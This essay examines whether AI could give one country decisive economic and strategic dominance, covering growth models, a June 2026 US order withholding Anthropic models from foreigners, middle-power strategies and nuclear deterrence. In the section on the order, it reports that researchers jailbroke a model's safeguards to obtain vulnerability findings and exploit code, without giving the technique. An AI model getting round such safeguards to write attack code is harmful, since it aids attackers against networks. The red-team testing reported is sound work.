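Washington gave way in both disputes because doing without its partners would have cost too much or taken too long. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the strongest case that AI could end its dependence on them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether a leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative.

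Rich economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a long time. If two countries both grow at 2 per cent a year and one starts out eight times as large as the other, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. Today a country can use its output to buy more machines, but it cannot buy more workers in the same way. With AI that does the work of people, output buys labour, which produces more output, which buys more labour. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. He describes this with the equation

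Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the number of years that have passed and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so that one twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose that k is 0.0005 per year and the world consists of two economies, of sizes 60 and 40, that do not trade. At first they grow at ordinary-looking rates of 3 and 2 per cent a year. After 30 years the larger has reached 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the smaller 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, so the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent.

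| Years | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 6% | 98% |

The larger economy's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first twenty years, then by seventeen in the next ten. A few months after year 33 the formula gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. In the example, output reaches this speed at about year 30. He thinks mature technology might allow output to double in weeks.

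Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI of this kind to accelerate growth significantly. A common reason is that the slowest parts of an economy hold back the rest. If AI made software and legal advice nearly free, growth would depend on construction, energy and whatever else remained expensive. Davidson makes the more extreme assumption that machines can do all physical work too. Someone who doubts that assumption can reject the formula without rejecting the rest of his reasoning about trade and copying.

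### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The formula ignores trade between countries. If the followers trade freely with one another, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast they grow. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, and the rest of the world got the same AI at the same time, the American share would fall from 25 to 10 per cent in twenty years, assuming economies of 25 and 75 and the same k as before.

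A leader has to start with more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. Davidson suggests that a lead in AI might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't grow eightfold. The comparison only makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's grows eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain started from a very small share and never produced more than about a tenth of the world's output, so its history is weak evidence about whether a country can pass one half.

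Alternatively, a bloc could pass the threshold together. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, which is true at market exchange rates. When output is adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries, all the advanced economies together account for only about 40 per cent, and this adjusted figure may be the better guide to how much a country can build.

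A leader that bullies its allies risks losing this advantage. The eight countries that Trump threatened in January belong to the American bloc that would supposedly outgrow the rest. If they turned to China or formed their own bloc, the United States would be back below one half.

Members of such a bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. He replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, and that they might use AI to make binding promises to each other. A single country would not face this problem, because its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. But shared ideology did not prevent the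 threats over Greenland, and Europeans might reasonably want the binding promises before joining a bloc.

### Doing without other countries

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the whole American AI industry depends on the Netherlands, one of the eight countries on Trump's list. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would hurt badly. He supposes that it might cut every country's output to a third, but points out that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could still outgrow the others. Because the leader could survive a breakdown in trade, it could also demand terms that kept it ahead. Or it could replace its foreign suppliers gradually and avoid the fall in output.

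He thinks a government might well accept such losses, since an economy that doubled every year, or even every week, would soon make them up. Under his formula, the recovery time depends heavily on when the loss comes. If the larger economy in the example fell from 60 to 20 at the start, it would need 67 years to get back to 60. A fall from 600 to 200 would take under seven years to repair, and one from 6,000 to 2,000 about eight months. These recovery times are probably too long, because rebuilding an industry that engineers already understand is quicker than developing it. But later losses should still be quicker to repair, so the leader's partners have most leverage while growth still looks normal.

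The threefold fall is only an assumption, and it treats the damage as evenly spread. A follower that controlled the one machine or mineral the leader lacked could do much more harm than it suffered, as the $170 million trade in rare earths shows. However large the leader is, it can remove this danger only if it can replace each critical import quickly.

Politicians may also have less patience than the argument requires. In January a 2 per cent fall in share prices helped make Trump drop a tariff plan. A president who proposed giving up two-thirds of national output to gain dominance later would face a stronger reaction, unless growth had already become so fast that voters hardly noticed.

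### Copying the leader

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than any other objection. Other countries can copy what the leading country had to discover, which is partly how Japan and then China grew faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by months. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate by publishing a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to learn how they work.

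The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Davidson expects American AI systems to be most profitable when they work with factories, machines and people, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might direct workers in an existing German plant as they build new kinds of robots. If several American companies competed to offer this service, the Germans would keep much of the profit, and the robots would stay in Germany and build the next generation there.

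A government could forbid such sales, but it would have to hold back many of its own companies, accept a smaller economy for a while, and risk losing customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson thinks that excluding other democracies from trade in order to dominate them would also offend many Americans. He sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI could impose the policy, or the United States and its allies could keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries, as they already do to some extent with chips. The allied version seems to him the most likely. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he does not know whether it would make that effort.

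He adds another route, through space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone else. If a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of those resources, its modest lead would become an overwhelming one. If it could claim only a proportional share, it would keep its lead but not widen it.

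### When an early lead lasts

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, tries to determine when a lead fades and when it reinforces itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through ordinary economic feedback until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance, barring a large outside shock. The definition concerns the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to.

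His model has two blocs and keeps track of the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. Leaving out hardware, and the constant terms that represent a head start, two equations describe the simplest case:

- change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap
- change in the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

The term b is the learning that comes from using AI, and c is the extra use that comes from having better AI. If followers copy well, a and d are negative, and each gap would shrink on its own. A lead can still grow if b × c is greater than a × d.

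Suppose, using invented numbers, that a and d are both −0.1, so that each gap would close by about a tenth a year without the other. Suppose also that the leader begins with twice the follower's output per person, with the advantage split evenly between better AI and wider use. After 30 years, the leader is only about 1.2 times as productive if b and c are 0.05, but about 22 times as productive if they are 0.15. Copying works equally well in both cases, and only the strength of the feedback between quality and use differs.

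This is the most important difference from Davidson's argument, in which the leader has to stop the spread of technology. Sytsma finds that rapidly self-improving AI is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. A bloc can also pull away because wide use of AI generates data and experience that improve the next models, or because the profits pay for more data centres than the follower can afford. A follower short of hardware cannot make full use of even the technology it copies. The follower gets more time if investment responds slowly to differences in productivity.

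Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. Both convergence and runaway dominance occurred across a broad range of them, so the simulations show that runaway dominance is a real possibility but not how probable it is. Its probability depends largely on how fast knowledge spreads and how much a bloc learns from using AI, and nobody has good measurements of either for AI as capable as the model assumes. Sytsma also assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, though he shows that dominance can occur without full replacement.

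In the model, measures the follower takes while the gap is small do much more than stronger ones taken later. They can delay or prevent dominance that comes from investment and wide use, but they do little against a leader whose AI is already improving itself. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch how fast rivals are putting AI to use and building hardware, instead of waiting for a particular model to appear. That is harder than what Europe did in January, when its governments could unite within days because the threat had a specific target, Greenland, and a specific date.

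The model has only one kind of good, so it cannot represent a country that is poor but has the only supply of something. This matters for places like Greenland. A bloc a hundred times as rich as its rivals, the level Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance, could lose all its trade with them and barely notice, so the threat of European tariffs would not deter it. It might still want a radar station or a mine on a particular island. The inhabitants would still own something the leader wanted, but the trade that had made taking it costly would no longer protect them.

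## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two AI models: how far exit was possible

In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European allies with tariffs but never imposed them. On 12 June his government went further and, without public warning, cut off all foreigners, including those allies' citizens, from two of the world's most capable AI models. The order lasted eighteen days and is the best test so far of what other countries can do when the leading state withholds its AI.

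### From release to recall

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. This made it useful for defending computer networks but also for attacking them, so the company gave it only to selected organisations. Around the start of June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, puts the number of institutions at 200.

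On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like attempts at hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

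The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. It objected that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

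The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld very little from foreign hackers, who could already use Kimi, and a good deal from foreign banks and hospitals trying to protect themselves.

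The government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Before the order, American export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal because the administration had been trying for much of the previous year to sell more American AI to its allies. The order was especially awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. British users lost access three days after the model came out.

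### What the allies did

President Macron of France raised the order at a G7 summit on 17 June, which Anthropic's chief executive also attended. Macron called it a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI, but said the restrictions were a bad thing and the reaction was in some respects "strictly nationalist". Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said any solution should not be "discriminatory against partners".

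In January the EU had prepared to retaliate over Greenland. In June it had an equally clear grievance and complained, but press reports mention no threat of retaliation. One reason may be that the order didn't single out Europe or demand anything from it. Governments may also have expected the ban to be short. A third possible reason, more worrying for them, is that tariffs on American goods would not have replaced the missing models, and a quarrel could have prolonged the ban.

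Some Europeans looked for other suppliers instead. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that the French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) described a wave of partnerships and investment meant to reduce the continent's dependence. Such projects take years, so they could not have influenced an order that lasted eighteen days.

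### Why Washington lifted the order

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

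Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a large allocation of computing power. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

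Anthropic was losing sales every day and, because it earned money abroad, had good reason to lobby against a ban on foreigners. But the government had more leverage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not have liked the government being able to switch off its best products. Anthropic also wanted federal contracts, and the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company had earlier turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove, but it made concessions after the order.

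Foreign users had one accidental protection, which was that Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. The order therefore cut off Americans too, and American companies put pressure on the government. That protection will probably not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are and where they come from. A company with such controls could have obeyed the June order without cutting off Americans. The partial approval of 26 June already separated the two groups, and when the ban ended four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

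The foreign employees could have mattered more. Anthropic's Canadian and British researchers suddenly could not use the models they had helped build, and if the ban had lasted months, some might have left for a company abroad. Nobody has shown that the risk of losing them influenced the government. This leverage is also weakening, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

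Rival models undermined the official reason for the ban, since there was little point in withholding capabilities that Kimi K2.7 also had. It is unclear whether officials found this persuasive. They lifted the controls only after Anthropic had blocked the technique, which suggests they still thought the technique mattered.

Diplomacy is the hardest to credit with ending the ban. The ban continued for almost two weeks after Macron's remarks, and the settlement was between the American government and an American company. The allies received no promise that there would not be another ban. In Pettit's terms, the American government stopped interfering but kept the power to interfere at will.

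The eighteen days were also an easy test. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had built anything important on it, and its users could go back to the model they had used the week before. Institutions that relied on Mythos had a harder time. Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding software flaws, so they had no equal substitute and had to wait.

### When a country can leave

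That difference between ordinary users and the Mythos partners is close to the one that Winter-Levy and his co-authors use to think about the future of middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that can't match the United States or China in AI. They consider two variables. One is how fast the best AI is improving. The other, which they call the "frontier premium", is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Together the two variables give four scenarios:

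| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the gap is small, a country that loses the best American model can switch to one nearly as good. In the slower of these two worlds, the main question is who makes better use of AI that everyone can get. In the faster one, a country can still get good models, but it has to reorganise its companies and public services quickly or fall behind others that do. In both, a country can leave any single supplier, but a cut-off would still be a nuisance because switching takes work and requires enough computers to run the replacement.

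If the gap is large but progress is slower, exit is a poor option. A government that loses access has to use clearly worse AI, but it has time to negotiate or build its own because the leading models aren't improving much.

In Chokepoint World, exit becomes impossible because one company or a few develop systems that others can't easily copy. They stop rivals from distilling their models and keep their other methods secret. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. The study predicts that American security agencies will push for limits on who may use the most powerful models, and it treats the June order as an early form of such limits. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* gives a reason why a leading state might restrict even friendly states' access. A government that thinks advanced AI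 decides wars will treat it as a military resource and keep it from third parties, since anything they have might reach its rival.

The variables aren't fully independent. If progress comes mostly from spending more on computing power, fast progress and a large lead for the country with the most computers may occur together. That makes Chokepoint World more likely than it would be if the variables were independent.

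How easily users can leave American models now depends on what they use them for. The best Chinese models nearly match the American ones on everyday questions, but not on long, difficult tasks or cyberattacks. A translation agency could therefore switch with little loss, while a national cyber-defence agency might find no adequate substitute. Governments should care most about users like the cyber-defence agency, even though there are far fewer of them, because a state that can't protect its power grid has little power to refuse another state's demands.

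### Building a model instead of renting one

The obvious remedy is for a state to have its own model. If it owns the weights, it can run the model for as long as it has computers, and no foreign government can switch it off. Before the June order, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, had already started an initiative to found European frontier laboratories. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) warned that without its own models Europe risked deepening its dependence.

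The difficulty is the cost. The Centre for Future Generations, discussing a European Union plan to pool computing power for such a project, cited an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Staying at the frontier would cost more still, because the project would have to train a new model every few months, build data centres for the next ones, and match the salaries that American companies pay.

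Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers and AI, thinks a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. Finance ministries would find this a lot to fund, but they have found larger sums for defence. Part of his reason, which the Greenland dispute also suggests, is that a country without economic leverage could do very little if the dominant power wanted its land or a military base.

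Whether the project is worth the money depends on which of the Carnegie scenarios comes true. If the gap is small, the project would largely duplicate what anyone could download. In Chokepoint World, it would spend four years trying to catch up with a frontier that was moving further ahead, using chips that the United States might refuse to sell. The project makes most sense if the gap is large and progress is slower. But governments have to decide before they know which scenario they will face, and a project that fell short of the frontier might still be worth having, because a model somewhat behind the frontier is a much better fallback than one far behind it.

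If states pooled their resources instead of buying access, each could keep a full copy of the weights and no member could later cut off another, although they would still need each other for the next model. Dividing the cost would be harder, for the same reasons that the alliances against Qin failed. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the American Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, argued in a July post that middle powers have no coherent basis for aligning with one another. An American official would naturally prefer that they not align, but Japan, Canada and Italy do face different neighbours and want different things from Washington.

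### Chokepoints

A cheaper idea is to control a chokepoint, meaning a supply the American AI industry can't do without, and threaten to withhold it. The most famous example is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Others are South Korean memory chips and Japanese chip-making equipment. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four paths for middle powers. The Carnegie study finds that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most. It points to Taiwan, which would be much worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

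The blogger guywj proposes in *The Future's Not Set* that middle powers pool their chokepoints and negotiate together for access to frontier models. If this worked, it would save them the $500 billion. If the coalition broke down, they would have learned that it doesn't work without spending much, and if it lasted a few years, it could become the framework for a joint model. Negotiating first and building later seems the most sensible order, provided that AI progress is slow enough to leave time for both.

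*The Limits of Leverage* (guywj), by the same writer, acknowledges that owning a chokepoint is easier than using it. The chokepoint usually belongs to a private company that wants to sell to its best customers. A government can force the company to stop, but that may deter people from founding similar companies there. Most middle powers also have only one or two sources of leverage.

Speed is a further problem. Anthropic's models became unavailable within hours of the letter. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-printing machines, factories that already had them would keep working, and the shortage would be felt over months and years as machines wore out and new factories stood half empty. Refusing to service existing machines would take effect sooner. Withholding memory chips would probably work faster still, because every new AI server needs them and South Korean companies make most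 of the advanced kind. But South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea. ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop Dutch production almost as easily as the Dutch could stop American chips. Either country would therefore be starting a contest that the United States can escalate.

Chokepoints can still be useful. China's restrictions on rare earths moved Washington within weeks, though China was less exposed to retaliation than the Netherlands is. The threat would be most credible if several countries made it together and agreed to share the losses. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* argues that such a policy would help the EU deter or answer American limits on chip exports. The EU has reason to worry about such limits. An earlier American policy restricted chip sales to most member states until Trump rescinded it, and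 he has since threatened new limits to get the EU to weaken its digital rules. The paper also suggests making access to European data and manufacturing capacity conditional on signing the AI Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary commitments for AI developers. This is meant to spread Europe's AI rules to other countries rather than to secure chips.

The coalition's purpose is also in dispute. Von Thun's *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* criticises *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of Europe losing access to American AI, for wanting a coalition mainly to secure access. He thinks the members should build the technology themselves, and that Europe has little to offer partners if it can't supply an alternative. The two aims support each other more than he allows, because a coalition that could credibly build its own model would get better terms for renting one, and might then not need to build it.

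### Switching to China

For most users, the practical alternative is a Chinese model. A European firm can download an open-weight model from Moonshot or Alibaba and run it on its own computers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can take that copy back.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simpler licence for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent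 misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The effect on a foreign user depends largely on how it gets the model. A company that has already downloaded one loses nothing. A company that wanted a Chinese supplier to install a closed model in a German data centre might need Beijing's permission. The draft leaves access through the programming interface open, but this is the access China could most easily withdraw later, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier or its government can cut the connection.

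A licence requirement for new releases would matter more over time than any single refusal. Suppose a country holds a downloaded model that is seven months behind the frontier and gets nothing newer. A year later, the model is nineteen months behind. If the leading companies doubled their pace that year, it would be 31 months behind, measured at the old pace. The copy still works as well as it did on the first day, which may be enough for answering letters but not for stopping new cyberattacks.

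Even a downloaded model needs chips to run on, and in Europe these are nearly always American designs. A European user who switches from an American model to a Chinese one therefore comes to depend on a Chinese developer and still depends on American chips.

Having two suppliers is still much better than having one, because the option of switching discourages each from overreaching. The rivalry also gives middle powers leverage. Forethought's newsletter on how they could avoid being left behind advised them to use the United States' need for their help in staying ahead of China, and to insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. The author conceded that securing this access would be hard, because it isn't clear what Britain, for example, could do if the United States took the help and then denied the access. The plan also works only while the race is close. If one side won decisively,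 its allies would no longer have a rival supplier to turn to, and the winner would no longer need their help.

### Leicht and Caffarra

If neither building nor threatening is enough, middle powers have to get the best terms they can as customers. Leicht has written the most about how to do this. He and Dean Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that the race middle powers can win is to put frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies, and in *Import Imperatives* he set out how they should import it from the United States. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he proposed a bargain he calls compute-for-access. American AI companies are short of computing power, so a middle power would let them build data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, at least on a par with the American commercial market.

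The June order is a problem for this bargain. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company was obeying its own government. Either Washington would have to give the guarantee, or the host country would need a way to retaliate if it were broken, such as cutting the electricity to the data centres. The host could do this, but it would be shutting down computers its own economy had come to use.

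In a later essay, "Alliance Engine", Leicht added European industry to the bargain. American laboratories would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply factories, data and engineering knowledge. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, quotes him as expecting allies to "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". The idea is that once an American model helps to run thousands of German and Italian factories, the American company would have a lot of income to lose, and each side would need the other too much to cheat.

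Caffarra rejects this entirely. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* and *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that profits go to whichever side has more bargaining power, that bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and that a factory loses its alternatives once one company's model is built into its operations. To be useful, the model would have to take in the firm's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence. The contract would promise fair terms, but hardly any contract holds in the long run as circumstances change. She thinks Europe has already made this mistake with search engines and app stores. The platforms were supposed to need the businesses built on them as much as the businesses needed the platforms, but there were two app stores and about two million apps, and the stores set the terms.

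Her best argument is that an American laboratory can lose any one factory with almost no effect, while a factory that loses the laboratory may stop working. The mutual need Leicht describes exists only between the laboratory and European industry as a whole, so Europe has leverage only if somebody bargains for all the factories together, as the European Commission does in trade. Otherwise, each firm would accept the terms it was offered.

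Caffarra is less convincing about the alternative. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, and her argument depends on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, having narrowed the gap with the leading models. They have narrowed it on everyday tasks but much less on the hardest ones, and the gap would be wider still in the Carnegie study's worst scenario. A manufacturer that refused to integrate in that scenario would keep its secrets and independence but might lose its customers to a competitor that had integrated.

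Leicht and Caffarra are partly worried about different things. In Lovett's terms, Leicht wants to reduce the imbalance of power, and Caffarra wants to reduce dependence, meaning the losses that leaving would bring. Deep integration could reduce the imbalance but increase dependence, so both can sound right. The June order gives Caffarra some support. Fable 5's users got through eighteen days without it because they had not yet built anything on it. After five years of integration, the same order would have stopped production lines. It would also have cost the American companies far more, and they might have gone to the White House sooner, but in June the company with the most to lose ended the matter by giving the government what it wanted.

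Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers don't need self-sufficiency if they keep some capacity of their own, a choice of suppliers, and the ability to switch between them. A factory could follow this advice by storing its data in its own systems, writing its software to work with several models, and practising the switch once a year. These steps would have made the June order a minor inconvenience. They cost little, and they work as long as one of the other models is good enough to switch to.

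## Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

When Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, other governments could do little except complain and wait. A country with nuclear weapons has at least one form of power that no foreign supplier can cut off. If some of its weapons would survive an attack, it can destroy the attacker's cities without needing an ally's army, a rival's technology or a market the attacker cares about. This second-strike capability is the firmest check on a hegemon, and the dispute over decisive AI superiority depends heavily on whether AI could remove it.

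### Why a second strike protects weak states

Before nuclear weapons, an invader usually had to beat a country's army before it could threaten to destroy the country's people. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear weapons ended this, because a state that is losing on the battlefield can still devastate the winner. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an invasion without a great power's protection. Sam Winter-Levy, a co-author of the Carnegie study of middle powers, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about.

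If runaway economic growth made a bloc a hundred times as rich as its rivals, the bloc might withstand a trade embargo, but on Fearon's account it still could not safely invade a country with a secure nuclear arsenal.

Fearon compares the old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is in dispute. This means its nuclear weapons best protect its territory and the survival of its government, and protect its other interests much less well. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not think Ukraine worth a nuclear war. North Korea's weapons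 have not freed it from sanctions either.

Only nine states can threaten nuclear retaliation themselves. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Some of them also promise to retaliate on behalf of allies, as the United States does for its NATO allies and for Japan, South Korea and Australia. Roughly 150 countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a formal promise of this kind. Such a promise doesn't protect an ally from the state that made it, so American weapons gave Denmark no protection from the United States in the Greenland dispute.

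### Three ways AI might defeat it

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in Foreign Affairs in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they described three ways an attacker could defeat a rival's second strike. It could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the command networks leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever weapons survived. An attacker would probably combine these methods, because missile defence can make up for a few missed weapons and disrupting command networks might buy time to find more.

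Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other. AI might pick out their faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors. It might also help find the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, since the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can study.

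A state hiding its nuclear forces can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A state can also defend itself without advanced technology, by building dummy launchers, hanging netting over roads or driving its missile trucks faster. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a long contest between hiders and finders, and predicts that AI will speed it up. Either side's lead might then be short and hard to measure.

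Nuclear powers have prepared for attacks on their command systems. They keep several separate networks, and some of their bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy finds cyberattacks the hardest part to judge, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable these networks are and AI might help the defenders as much as the attackers. Fearon expects the damage from a cyberattack to be temporary in most cases, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

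Missile defence is difficult mainly because a missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and can release decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Nuclear powers are also developing weapons that avoid such defences. Russia has been working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and in October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda think Burevestnik is probably still several years from deployment.

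### Certainty without a rehearsal

Unlike most military plans, a disarming nuclear attack has to work almost perfectly the first time, because one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the attacker would need close to 100 per cent certainty. They doubt that AI could provide it, largely because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Practising against the real submarines or networks could look like the beginning of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of its enemy's best-kept secrets.

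Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success for a plan that depends on thousands of uncertain steps. A forecaster learns how reliable its predictions are by comparing them with results, and here there are no results to compare. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only about 37 per cent. Real steps would not be independent. A backup could make up for one failure, but a single successful deception could ruin many steps at once.

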